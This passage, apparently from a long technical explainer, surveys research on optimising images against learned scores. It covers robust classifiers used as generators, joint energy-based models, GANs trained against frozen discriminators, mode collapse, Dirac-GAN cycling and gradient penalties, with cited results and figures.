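where L is the classifier's error on image x with label y, and δ is the perturbation. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a standard design, ResNet-50, in this way on ImageNet. For each photograph, a seven-step search looked for the most damaging δ of length 3 or less, and the training algorithm then adjusted the weights so that the network labelled the altered photograph correctly. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers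 in an image, a length of 3 comes to about two of the 256 brightness levels, which is hard to see.

Adversarial training stops a classifier from relying on features that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Suppose an input has two numbers, both with very little noise. The first is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs. A standard classifier can rely on the second as much as on the first by giving it a weight 100 times larger. Its gradient then points almost entirely along the second number, so a search for "cat" changes something that nobody would notice. An adversary that can change each number by up to 0.05 can push a cat's second number from +0.01 to −0.04, well past the −0.01 of a real dog, while the first falls no lower than 0.95. The second number now misleads the classifier, so training shrinks its weight, and the gradient comes to point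 along the first. Ilyas and colleagues call features like the second number non-robust. Once the classifier stops relying on them, raising the score requires a change that people can see.

Ordinary training does not constrain the gradient in this way. Adding 100 to every raw score doesn't change the probabilities, so scores of 105 and 103 give the same 0.88 for "face" as the 5 and 3 in the earlier example. The added amount can vary from image to image, as long as it is the same for every class. The gradient of the raw score then includes the gradient of that amount, which can be anything. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its accuracy stays the same, and takes its gradients from an adversarially trained classifier instead.

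Perceptually aligned gradients are gradients that look meaningful to people. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes them to off-manifold robustness, which means that the network responds less to changes that lead away from natural images than to changes from one natural image to another. The gradients of such networks resemble the output of a diffusion model, which estimates the direction in which images become more probable. The paper distinguishes weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, which differ in their effects on accuracy and on how the gradients look.

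### One robust classifier as an image generator

Santurkar and colleagues started each image from a blurry sample, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to real photographs of the chosen class. They then took 60 gradient steps to raise the class score, staying within a distance of 40 from the start. That distance is about 13 times the perturbation length used in training, so the search went well beyond the range the classifier was trained on. Many of the results were still recognisable animals and objects, even though the classifier correctly labelled only 45% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

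Santurkar and colleagues got conflicting results from their two quality measures. The Inception Score is high when a recognition network labels each image confidently and the whole set covers many classes. The robust classifier's images scored 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, then the leading GAN, but below the 331.9 of real photographs. However, their FID, for which lower is better, was 36.0, against 7.4 for BigGAN. The researchers explain that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks, so the recognition network behind the Inception Score was likely to be overconfident about them.

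A robust feature may also not be part of the object being classified. In one test, a classifier was adversarially trained to separate horses from zebras under a different limit on the perturbations. It seems to have associated "horse" with blue sky, and maximising "horse" on a picture of a zebra failed to produce a plausible horse. Small perturbations don't remove a blue sky, so adversarial training doesn't discourage a classifier from using the sky if it predicts the label.

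More than one way of making a classifier robust produces the effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over noisy copies of the input. With a standard network, the same optimisation mostly gave a grainy version of the starting image. *MAGIC* (2022) found that a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against only very small perturbations, is enough for making images and loses less accuracy. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a robust classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model, which has a strong prior of its own.

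### Training one network to classify and generate

Newer work makes use of the freedom in a classifier's raw scores. Since their overall level has no effect on the class probabilities, a network can use that level to represent how plausible the image itself is. Will Grathwohl and colleagues proposed this in 2019 under the name joint energy-based model (JEM). If f(x)[y] is the raw score of image x for class y, the model sets

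p(x) = Σ exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

where the sum runs over all classes and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This gives a classifier the p(x) that Nguyen and colleagues had wanted. Training raises the overall level on real images and lowers it on images that a search through the network's own scores has found. As *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes, the original method ran about 20 search steps for every update of the weights. It was unstable, and its images were poor.

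Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, made the idea work on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Their search starts from photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes and alters them by gradient ascent to raise the network's plausibility score. The network then learns to tell the resulting images from real ImageNet photographs, like a GAN's discriminator but with the search in place of a generator. It also learns to classify images under adversarial perturbations.

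| Network | Training | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training only | 64.91% | 15.12 |
| ResNet-50 | Joint, 15 search steps | 61.31% | 6.87 |
| ResNet-50 | Joint, 30 search steps | 55.96% | 5.28 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | Joint, 110 search steps | 75.78% | 3.29 |

The largest network's FID of 3.29 matches that of VAR-d16 (3.30), a dedicated image generator, though the best generators in the comparison do better, at 1.73. Yin and colleagues list an FID of 44.46 for the large network trained only adversarially, but with zero search steps, so that figure seems to describe the unaltered starting photographs. This makes the ResNet-50 rows the fairer comparison, and they show that a longer search during training gives more realistic images and a less accurate classifier.

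Their analysis also suggests why maximising such a score need not lead away from the data. In the one-dimensional example, the score 2x kept rising past the last real example. Yin and colleagues derive that, at the optimum of their training, the plausibility score is the same for every real image. Once a search reached real images, moving away from them would not raise this score, although the class score would still be higher for images whose class is unmistakable. A real network only approximates this optimum. It has learned to reject what a particular search finds from particular starting points, and Yin and colleagues generate images with the same kind of search, running it for 36 steps with the largest network. Their results do not show that a far longer or different search would also end at a realistic image.

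So the network is frozen while it makes a picture, but much of its success comes from earlier rounds in which it was still being updated. The same applies to versions of CLIP that have had extra adversarial training. In the comparison by D'Orazio and colleagues, the largest of these reached an FID of 23.4, almost equal to latent diffusion's 23.3, but its caption similarity was only 33.5. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this work with a method that gives real, perturbed and generated images similar plausibility scores. The paper reports high robustness and accuracy close to that of an ordinary classifier, on small images and on parts of ImageNet.

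### Whether realistic gradients prove robustness

Robust networks have meaningful-looking gradients, and there is some support for the converse, that a network with meaningful-looking gradients is hard to fool. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients, without using adversarial examples. The classifiers became considerably more robust, and better alignment went with more robustness. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that this benefit was small on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset than the others Ganz and colleagues used. It also reports much larger gains on the full ImageNet from its own variant, which aligns the gradients with the edges in each image.

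These experiments show that training for aligned gradients can make a network more robust, but not every network with such gradients is robust. One counterexample is "ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that Stanislav Fort, one of the two inventors of DAS, had earlier proposed with Balaji Lakshminarayanan. Its classifier examines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the results. Optimising a blank image towards "cat" with this classifier produced a picture with cat-like features, and the classifier did well on standard robustness tests. But when Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues ran stronger tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), its accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 images fell from over 60% to about 10%. They point out that an older defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients but little robustness.

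A likely reason is that the stack of resolutions shapes the gradient much as the layers do in DAS. The gradient passes back through the coarse copies, so it picks up broad structure whether or not the classifier has stopped relying on faint patterns. The pictures would then look meaningful partly because of the resolutions, and a proper search could still find small harmful perturbations.

Even networks that are robust by strict tests have learned less about natural images than their gradients suggest. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) took the inputs that networks confidently assign to a class and compared the main directions in which they vary with those of natural images. The overlap was no better than chance for standard networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones. Most inputs that a robust classifier confidently classifies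 are therefore still unlike photographs, and getting recognisable images from it depends on where the search starts and how far it goes.

### What the prior contributes

The best evidence for what the score and the prior each contribute comes from experiments that remove one aid at a time, as D'Orazio and colleagues did on 1,000 captions. Their full method starts from a small network trained to withstand perturbations to its weights, which keeps the layout of the picture stable. Without this training, similarity to the caption rose from 38.8 to 43.0, but the FID worsened from 107.1 to 121.0. Removing the pull towards real photographs also raised the similarity and made the images less realistic, with harsher colours and duplicated small objects.

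All but one of these aids kept the optimiser away from images that CLIP scored higher but that looked worse. The exception was the schedule that fills in coarse structure first. Removing it lowered similarity to 30.5 and raised FID to 185.1, so the schedule helped the optimiser find higher-scoring images as well as making them look more natural.

CLIP can therefore steer the search towards a castle rather than a cat, but it does not keep the search among pictures that look like photographs. Even a discriminator's score, in CoachGAN, improved the faces only while the generator limited the search to images it could make.

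## What a generator learns from a frozen discriminator

Training a generator against a frozen discriminator raises the average score the discriminator gives the generator's outputs over all the random inputs z. The generator gets no reward for turning different z into different outputs, so it will probably turn many of them into the same output. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this collapse in 2014 and called it "the Helvetica scenario".

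### The best generator for a fixed discriminator

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, state the extreme case. The optimal generator for any fixed discriminator puts all its output on the single point that the discriminator scores highest. The derivation is short:

1. With D frozen, the first term of the value function, E[log D(x)], is a constant, because it depends only on real images. The generator can affect only its own term, which in practice means raising the average of log D(G(z)).
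2. Let x* be the highest-scoring point. For every z, D(G(z)) is at most D(x*), so the average of log D(G(z)) is at most log D(x*).
3. A generator that outputs x* for every z reaches this limit. Any generator that sometimes outputs a lower-scoring point has a lower average.

The argument holds only if a highest-scoring point exists. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) states the result for a continuous discriminator and a compact space of outputs, which together guarantee such a point. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 form a compact space. If several points tie for the highest score, the generator can divide its output among them without lowering its average score, which is why *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) describes the optimum as "a sum of deltas", meaning a distribution concentrated on separate points. If the discriminator gives every image the same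 score, every generator is optimal.

A real generator can easily produce the same output for every z, since this only requires setting the weights that multiply z to zero. But it may not be able to produce x* exactly, and training may stop long before the optimum. The result describes the outcome of unlimited training against a frozen discriminator if the generator is flexible enough.

### Losing variety and losing realism

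A generator that outputs only x* has lost all variety, but its outputs are unrealistic only if x* is. *Image Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on diverse faces that ends up producing one particular face, which happens to fool the discriminator. The discriminator scores each image separately, so repetition doesn't lower the generator's score. The repeated image could be a convincing face or nonsense that the discriminator scores highly.

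Mode collapse is a loss of variety in the generator's output. A mode is a peak or cluster in the data, such as one of the ten digits in a set of handwritten numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls collapse a failure of coverage, in which the generator has high fidelity in a few regions and misses the others. Metz and colleagues say that dropping modes generally makes the samples look better. The generator can use all its capacity on the most common and typical kinds of image. Someone who looks at a few dozen samples may therefore prefer the collapsed generator.

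The opposite combination, varied outputs that look poor, also occurs. Montero and Lisani (2025), in *Enhancing Underwater Images Using Deep Learning with Subjective Image Quality Integration*, trained a classifier on 6,345 underwater photographs that experts had labelled as high or low quality. It was right on 94% of another 22,870 images. They then froze it and trained a generator to turn poor photographs into ones the classifier would rate highly, with a penalty for differing from the original. The outputs stayed varied because the generator started from photographs instead of random numbers and the penalty tied each output to its own photograph. The classifier gave the outputs good scores, but they looked poor.

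Montero and Lisani kept the classifier frozen but gave the generator a high-quality reference image to match for each photograph, which produced much better pictures. When they also updated the classifier during training, an automatic measure of underwater image quality rose from 2.92 to 3.05, close to the reference images' 3.09. Most of the visible improvement therefore came from the reference images, and updating the classifier added a smaller gain.

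### Why an optimal discriminator does not measure realism

The underwater classifier was trained only on photographs, never on a generator's outputs. But the earlier example with two bell curves showed that even a perfect discriminator would not be safe to optimise against. A second example shows what a generator would end up producing if it did so.

Suppose that the real data follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The generator's outputs follow a narrower one, also centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The logarithm of the density ratio is then

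log(p_data(x) / p_G(x)) = −x²/2 + 2x² − log 2 = 1.5x² − log 2

The log 2 appears because the generator's curve is half as wide as the data's, and so twice as high at its peak. The optimal discriminator D* turns the ratio of the two curves' heights at each point into a score between 0 and 1.

| x | Score D*(x) | Density of the real data, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.61 |
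| 2 | 0.995 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.999997 | 0.011 |
| 5 | about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000004 |

The most typical real value, x = 0, gets the lowest score, and the score rises as real examples become rarer. The scores are nevertheless all correct. Values near 0 are twice as common in the generator's outputs as in the real data, so an example near 0 probably came from the generator.

If the generator is now trained against this frozen discriminator, the slope of the log ratio, 3x, pushes every output away from 0, and pushes harder the further out it is. If the generator multiplies a standard normal z by a width s, its average log ratio is 1.5s² − log 2. This is 0.81 at s = 1, where the generator would match the real data exactly, and 149 at s = 10, so training increases s past 1 and keeps going. If the generator maximises log D instead, the push weakens as D approaches 1 but never reverses.

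No point scores highest here, because x can grow without limit. If outputs had to lie between −5 and 5, a flexible generator would produce only those two values. Both would be unrealistic, because real data lie that far out only about once in 1.7 million draws.

Updating the discriminator stops the runaway. For a generator of width s, the slope of the new optimal log ratio is

x(1/s² − 1)

This points outward when s is below 1 and inward when s is above 1, and it vanishes when the widths match.

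A generator that starts out too wide gives a different result. At s = 2, the log ratio is log 2 − 0.375x², which peaks at x = 0 with a score of 2/3. Freezing that discriminator drives all the output to 0, the most typical real value, so the output stays realistic but loses its variety. With images, it might not even stay realistic, because the point of highest density may not be typical, as with the coin that lands heads a thousand times. The real data are the same in both cases and both discriminators are optimal, but their maxima lie in different places because they were fitted to different generators.

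In both cases, the frozen score initially moves the generator in the right direction, widening a narrow one and narrowing a wide one. Goodfellow and colleagues proved more generally that the generator's distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update and the updates are small enough. The proof assumes unlimited capacity and changes the distribution itself rather than a network's weights. Still, it indicates that the problem is continuing to follow a score after the generator has moved away from the distribution for which that score was correct.

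### Freezing the discriminator of a finished GAN

In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) tested what happens to a good generator when its discriminator stops learning. They trained three standard kinds of GAN on MNIST and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps each. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for up to 10,000 more steps. In all six experiments, the generator's loss fell, meaning it was improving by the frozen discriminator's measure, but its pictures completely lost their quality.

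Farnia and Ozdaglar also ran a version in which the discriminator could respond. Before each generator step, they adjusted the discriminator for 50 optimisation steps, starting from its frozen weights and penalising large moves away from them. The pictures now largely kept their quality, and in five of the six experiments the loss changed little. In the sixth it still fell, but only about a third as much as before. They judged quality from sample images, not scores, but the contrast is strong evidence that freezing the discriminator caused the loss of quality, because both versions started from the same trained networks. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) also reports that optimising a finished generator alone lowers the loss but makes the generated distribution worse.

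A Nash equilibrium is a state in which neither network can improve its own objective by changing alone. The experiments show that these GANs had not reached one, although their pictures were good. A generator that matched the data perfectly would be in equilibrium with a discriminator that scores everything 1/2. Freezing that discriminator would do no harm, because a constant score gives the generator no gradient to follow. Farnia and Ozdaglar attribute their generators' failure to reach this point to the restrictions that modern GANs place on the generator.

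In a result related to the narrow-generator example, they also prove that a GAN has no Nash equilibrium if the real data follow a bell curve wider than any the generator can produce, because the generator can always gain against the current optimal discriminator by shifting its outputs sideways. When the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce, some types of GAN do have an equilibrium. *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* (2019) argues more broadly that training both networks at once stabilises good generators that would be unstable if either network stayed fixed.

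### The missing gradient term

Ordinary GAN training also treats the discriminator as fixed, though only for one step at a time. Metz and colleagues make this explicit by writing out how the value function f changes with the generator's weights θ_G when the discriminator's weights θ_D change in reply:

df/dθ_G = ∂f/∂θ_G + (∂f/∂θ_D) · (dθ_D/dθ_G)

The direct term, ∂f/∂θ_G, gives the effect of changing the generator while the discriminator stays fixed. The response term, the product on the right, adds the effect of the discriminator changing in response. Ordinary training uses only the direct term, so Metz and colleagues describe each generator step as a partial collapse towards a single point. The response term counteracts this collapse because an updated discriminator would lower the score of any point where the generator concentrated its output.

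An unrolled GAN estimates both terms by looking ahead:

1. Simulate K training steps of the discriminator against the current generator.
2. Compute the generator's gradient through all K simulated steps, and update the generator.
3. Discard the simulated steps and give the real discriminator one ordinary update.

With K = 0 this is ordinary training. As K grows very large, the response term disappears again, because a discriminator at its optimum gains nothing from a further small change to its weights. This agrees with the 2014 convergence proof and qualifies the phrase "partial collapse", because a small enough step against an optimal discriminator goes in the right direction. The response term matters when the discriminator has not reached its optimum.

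The first test used two-dimensional points from eight small clusters evenly spaced around a circle of radius 2. Under ordinary training, the generator put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and moved around the circle without settling. With ten unrolling steps, its output soon covered all eight clusters and continued to do so.

Metz and colleagues ran two more experiments on the same ring, varying how far the discriminator lagged. When they kept the discriminator close to its optimum, training became stable at three unrolling steps with or without the response term. When the generator took five steps for each discriminator step, five unrolling steps were enough with the response term, but ten were needed without it.

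Metz and colleagues also trained the generator against a group of five discriminators saved at different times, and replaced them less and less often. Longer delays between replacements made training less stable, and eventually the outputs left the plotted area, losing realism as well as variety. They suggest that the generator exploits the old discriminators' errors outside the regions where those discriminators were trained.

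### Counting a thousand modes

To measure the variety of generated images, Metz and colleagues stacked three random MNIST digits into the red, green and blue channels of one picture. Each of the 1,000 possible combinations counts as a mode. They drew 25,600 samples from each trained generator, used a separate classifier to read the digits, and counted the combinations that appeared at least once. They used small networks because GANs of reasonable size covered all 1,000 modes without unrolling.

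| Size of the discriminator relative to the generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 30.6 | 65.4 | 236.4 | 327.2 |
| One half | 628.0 | 523.6 | 732.0 | 817.4 |

Ten steps of unrolling raised coverage more than tenfold with the weaker discriminator and by about 30% with the stronger one. The drop at one step of unrolling in the second row is smaller than the standard error of the result without unrolling, so it may be noise. The count is also a poor measure of realism, because a digit classifier assigns some digit to any picture, including static.

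Unrolling did not work as well with other networks. In a later comparison using a standard architecture, *VEEGAN* (2017) found that unrolled GANs covered only 48.7 of the 1,000 modes. *PacGAN* (2017) used a simpler remedy, a discriminator that scores several samples together, which makes near-identical images easier to identify as generated. With this change, a GAN that had covered at most 99 modes on average covered all 1,000 in every trial. The change also removes an assumption behind the single-point result, that the discriminator scores each output alone. If it scores groups, a varied set of outputs can score higher than many copies of the best one, even when the discriminator is frozen.

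*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes collapse to the use of a single boundary to separate all the real images from all the generated ones. The generator can then succeed by moving its outputs just past that boundary, wherever they land. The paper's loss compares each generated image with a real one, which in effect places a boundary near every real image. With the same regularisation, this loss covered all 1,000 modes, while the classic loss covered 693. But the improvement depends on training both networks. Against a frozen discriminator, the generator still does best under the comparison loss by producing a single point, since the output that compares best with one real image also compares best with every other.

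### Generators trained to fool extra classifiers

A frozen network need not be the generator's only source of feedback. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated “knowledge gaps”*, combined a frozen classifier with an ordinary, co-trained discriminator:

1. They trained a pool of GANs independently, from different random starting weights.
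2. They trained classifiers to distinguish real images from those of several GANs in the pool, and froze them.
3. They trained new GANs from scratch, whose generators had to raise the frozen classifier's score as well as that of their own discriminator. A number φ set the weight of the classifier.
4. They trained new classifiers on the new GANs' images, and repeated the cycle.

Generators using DCGAN, a small early design, were trained on handwritten digits. At high values of φ, they learned to fool the frozen classifier in their loss, but not other classifiers trained for the same task. Their digits also got worse as φ grew. At the largest values, the frozen classifier supplied almost the whole objective, so this is close to training against a frozen network alone.

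By contrast, when StyleGAN2 was trained on photographs of faces, a φ of 0.001 was enough for its generators to fool the frozen classifier early in training. They also fooled classifiers of the same design that weren't used in the training. The table shows five rounds with ResNet-50 classifiers. From round 1 on, the generators had to fool one classifier from every earlier round. Accuracy here is the share of generated images that a classifier recognised as generated.

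| Round of GANs | Accuracy of round-0 classifiers | Accuracy of classifiers trained on that round | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 36.98 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 99.6% | 36.62 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 95.7% | 36.67 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 93.1% | 36.39 |
| 4 | 5.3% | 85.8% | 36.83 |

The images became neither better nor worse by FID. By round 1, the generators had replaced their original flaws with others that the frozen round-0 classifiers could not detect. Those classifiers found almost no flaws in the images, but a new classifier of the same design caught 99.6% of them. The faces probably stayed realistic because of the co-trained discriminator and the tiny weight on the classifier. The comparison with DCGAN can't separate these causes, because the networks, data and weights all differed.

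Pathak and Dufour tested each classifier on generators whose images it had not trained on, so the flaws it detected must be common to separately trained GANs. If each generator's flaws were random, a classifier trained on images from 15 generators would have been poor at detecting images from a sixteenth. Pathak and Dufour infer that generators of the same design tend to develop the same flaws first, and shift to the same next set when a classifier penalises those. Accuracy fell in later rounds, which may mean that the generators' flaws eventually become less alike.

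Different classifier designs detected different flaws. Generators trained to fool one ResNet-50 classifier got past other ResNet-50s about 95% of the time, but Inception-v3, an image classifier with a different design, still caught 51% of their images. When the generators had to fool only the classifier from the previous round, they alternated between two sets of flaws, and the classifier from two rounds earlier could readily detect those flaws again.

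## Why training both networks together is unstable

A discriminator that keeps learning can penalise each new flaw in the generator's images. But training two networks against each other is often unstable. The generator may stop improving, switch back and forth between different kinds of image, or suddenly start producing nonsense after a long period of progress.

The generator repeatedly finding and exploiting errors in the discriminator may explain some of the instability, but not all of it. When the generator exploits errors, its score is high while its images are poor, and several well-understood failures of GAN training don't fit that pattern. The instability of GANs is therefore weaker evidence that optimisers exploit learned scores than it would be if exploitation were the only cause.

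### A discriminator that separates the data perfectly

In the earlier examples with bell curves, real and generated values overlapped everywhere, so the optimal discriminator had a slope the generator could follow. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) showed why images are different. A generator's images form a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and photographs also seem to lie near such a surface. Two such surfaces hardly ever coincide, much as two bent wires in a room usually miss each other or touch only at isolated points.

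Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, under these conditions, some discriminator separates real from generated images perfectly, apart from a negligible set where the surfaces meet. It outputs 1 on and immediately around the real images, and 0 on and immediately around the generated ones. Its gradient is therefore zero at almost every real or generated image, so the generator, which learns only from that gradient, learns nothing. This holds even if the surfaces are extremely close and the generated images are excellent. The 2014 convergence proof does not cover this case because it compares probability densities, and a distribution on a thin surface has no density over the whole space of images.

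Arjovsky and Bottou tested this on DCGAN, a small, early GAN design. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, stopped updating the generator, and trained a discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy approached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the good pictures from the longest run. Under the original objective, the gradient reaching the generator shrank quickly, in the best case by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator steps.

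The usual remedy is to train the generator to maximise log D instead of minimising log(1 − D). If s is the discriminator's raw score, so that D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then the derivative of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, and the derivative of log D is 1 − D. For a generated image that the discriminator firmly rejects, with s = −10, these are about −0.00005 and 0.99995. Maximising log D therefore gives the generator almost the full gradient of s.

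However, that slope may carry little information. Labelling images correctly requires s to be very low on generated images, but hardly constrains how s varies among them. Arjovsky and Bottou modelled the errors in the discriminator and in its gradient as independent random noise. Under this model, the generator's update follows a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance, so averaging over more samples doesn't make the update more reliable. They admit that independence is too strong an assumption, but in their experiments the gradient did grow larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the GAN had already converged. Following this noisy gradient made the images worse.

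When gradients vanish, the discriminator classifies every image correctly and the generator is stuck with a low score, so the generator is not exploiting the discriminator. The noisy updates are a less clear case because the generator is following errors in the discriminator's gradient, but it is moving at random and has not found a way to score well.

### Cycling in the Dirac-GAN

Training can also fail when the gradient is strong and accurate. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) showed this in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* with a GAN they call the Dirac-GAN, which has only two adjustable numbers, one for each network.

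Every real example is the number 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, so it is perfect when θ = 0. The discriminator's output for an input x is ψ·x, a straight line through the origin with slope ψ. The sign convention is the reverse of the usual one: a high output means "generated" and a low output means "real". The value function is

L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0), where f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

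Training changes ψ to raise L and θ to lower it. With a step size of h, updating both at once gives

θ ← θ − h · f′(ψθ) · ψ

ψ ← ψ + h · f′(ψθ) · θ

Here f′(t) = 1/(1 + e^t), which is always positive and equals 1/2 at t = 0. With infinitely small steps, the pair (θ, ψ) moves around a circle. The table shows one turn, starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0.

| Point in the turn | θ | ψ | What happens next |
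|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | The line is flat, so θ stays put while ψ rises |
| One quarter | 0 | 1 | The generator is exactly right, but the line is at its steepest and pushes θ below 0 |
| Halfway | −1 | 0 | The line is flat again, and ψ falls below 0 |
| Three quarters | 0 | −1 | The generator is right again, and the line pushes θ above 0 |

Steps of ordinary size make matters worse. If k stands for h · f′(ψθ), then after one step

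(θ − kψ)² + (ψ + kθ)² = (1 + k²)(θ² + ψ²)

The cross terms cancel, so the distance from the solution θ = ψ = 0 grows at every step, however small h is, and the path spirals outward. Near the solution, with h = 0.1, one turn takes about 126 steps and increases the distance by about 17%. When Mescheder and colleagues updated the two numbers alternately, the path became a stable loop that never reached the solution.

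Extra discriminator steps do not stop the cycling. Whenever θ is not 0, a steeper line separates θ from 0 more confidently, so there is no optimal slope for the extra steps to reach. Training with the log D objective converges to the solution in the limit of infinitely small steps, but Mescheder and colleagues found that it converges extremely slowly.

With the discriminator frozen, the generator's number keeps moving in one direction instead of cycling. If ψ stays at 1 and h is 0.1, the number falls by 0.027 per step at θ = 1, by 0.05 at θ = 0, and by 0.099 at θ = −5. It is still speeding up when it passes the real value.

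The cycling resembles exploitation in one way, because in the second and fourth quarters of each turn the discriminator rates the generated number as more real than the real data. But the discriminator has no weakness that a better network would lack. Mescheder and colleagues show that, for this problem, a discriminator limited to straight lines is as powerful as one that can be any function. Its only fault is that it is slightly out of date, which is enough to keep the system cycling forever.

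### Gradient penalties and Lipschitz limits

A gradient penalty makes the discriminator pay for being steep. In the Dirac-GAN, subtracting (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective changes its update to

ψ ← ψ + h · (f′(ψθ) · θ − γψ)

The new term pulls the slope towards zero and acts like friction on a pendulum. Near the solution, the behaviour of the system depends on the two numbers

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4)

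For any positive γ, both numbers have a negative real part, so small enough steps lead to the solution. The path spirals inwards when γ is below 1, and the rotation disappears at γ = 1. Increasing the penalty further slows the system down. At γ = 10, the number closer to zero is about −0.025, compared with −0.5 at γ = 1, so the system takes roughly 20 times as long to settle.

For images, the troublesome slopes point away from the surface on which the real images lie. A discriminator can be steep in those directions without misjudging any real images, so ordinary training doesn't flatten it, even if the generator is already perfect. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two penalties based on the squared length of the discriminator's gradient. R1 averages it over real images, and R2 averages it over generated ones. They proved that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough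 to a solution and some technical conditions hold. In their experiments, R1 kept training stable on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on 1,024-by-1,024-pixel celebrity faces, while training without it soon led to mode collapse.

A Lipschitz limit restricts the discriminator's steepness directly. A function D has a Lipschitz constant of K if |D(x) − D(y)| is at most K times the distance between x and y. Wasserstein GANs require such a limit, which keeps the discriminator's objective informative even when the two surfaces do not touch, but does not stop the cycling. In the Dirac-GAN with a limit of 1, the best slope jumps between −1 and 1 as θ changes sign, and the discriminator cannot follow the jump in a fixed number of steps. WGAN-GP, a common way of enforcing the limit, penalises slopes that differ from 1, so it keeps a slope even when the generator is perfect. A zero-centred penalty such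 as R1 pulls the slope towards 0 instead.

None of this makes it safe to freeze a discriminator. A Lipschitz limit restricts how much the score can rise per unit of distance, but a generator that moves far enough can still raise it a lot. In the Dirac-GAN, a discriminator frozen with a slope of 1 satisfies the limit but still drives θ away from the data indefinitely.

### Misleading gradients

Exploitation more plausibly plays a role in another failure, where the generator learns to produce patterns that raise the discriminator's score without making an image more realistic. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which is also used to craft adversarial perturbations. This failure occurs if that gradient mostly points towards such patterns.

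Arjovsky and Bottou had already described one way for this to happen. They suggested adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs, so that the two thin surfaces blur and overlap. But if the generator is then trained on images without noise, its outputs lie on a surface so thin that the discriminator can make errors there without increasing its loss. They warned that this would make the discriminator very vulnerable to adversarial examples and lead to meaningless samples, so they proposed adding noise in the generator's updates too.

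Liu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial symmetric GANs*, argued that ordinary GANs have only half of the protection they need. The generator's images work rather like adversarial examples, and the discriminator trains on them with the label "generated". It never trains on perturbed real images. Their method, AS-GAN, adds these:

1. Update the discriminator on real and generated images as usual.
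2. Change every pixel value of the real images by 1/255, in the direction that most lowers the discriminator's score for them.
3. Update the discriminator again, with the perturbed images still labelled real.
4. Update the generator.

They measured the FID with two network designs.

| Dataset | DCGAN | DCGAN with AS-GAN | ResNet | ResNet with AS-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.05 | 25.50 | 22.92 | 21.84 |
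| CIFAR-100 | 28.60 | 26.54 | 25.63 | 25.38 |
| Celebrity faces | 20.45 | 10.90 | 25.72 | 11.71 |
| Bedrooms | 25.36 | 18.08 | 175.70 | 45.96 |

The discriminators also became harder to fool. Perturbations of 1/255 reduced an ordinary ResNet discriminator's accuracy on real images from 98% to 50%, while the AS-GAN discriminator was still 93% accurate. The AS-GAN discriminator's gradients showed outlines of faces, while the ordinary network's looked like static. FID improved most on bedrooms, where the ordinary GAN had barely learned.

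Li, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. For many generated images that the discriminator rejected, they found another input z that gave a nearly identical image which the discriminator accepted. This proves that the generator can produce such images, but not that training steers it towards them. Their method, Direct Adversarial Training (DAT), perturbs real and generated images before the discriminator trains on them, moving each image's score towards the average score of the other kind.

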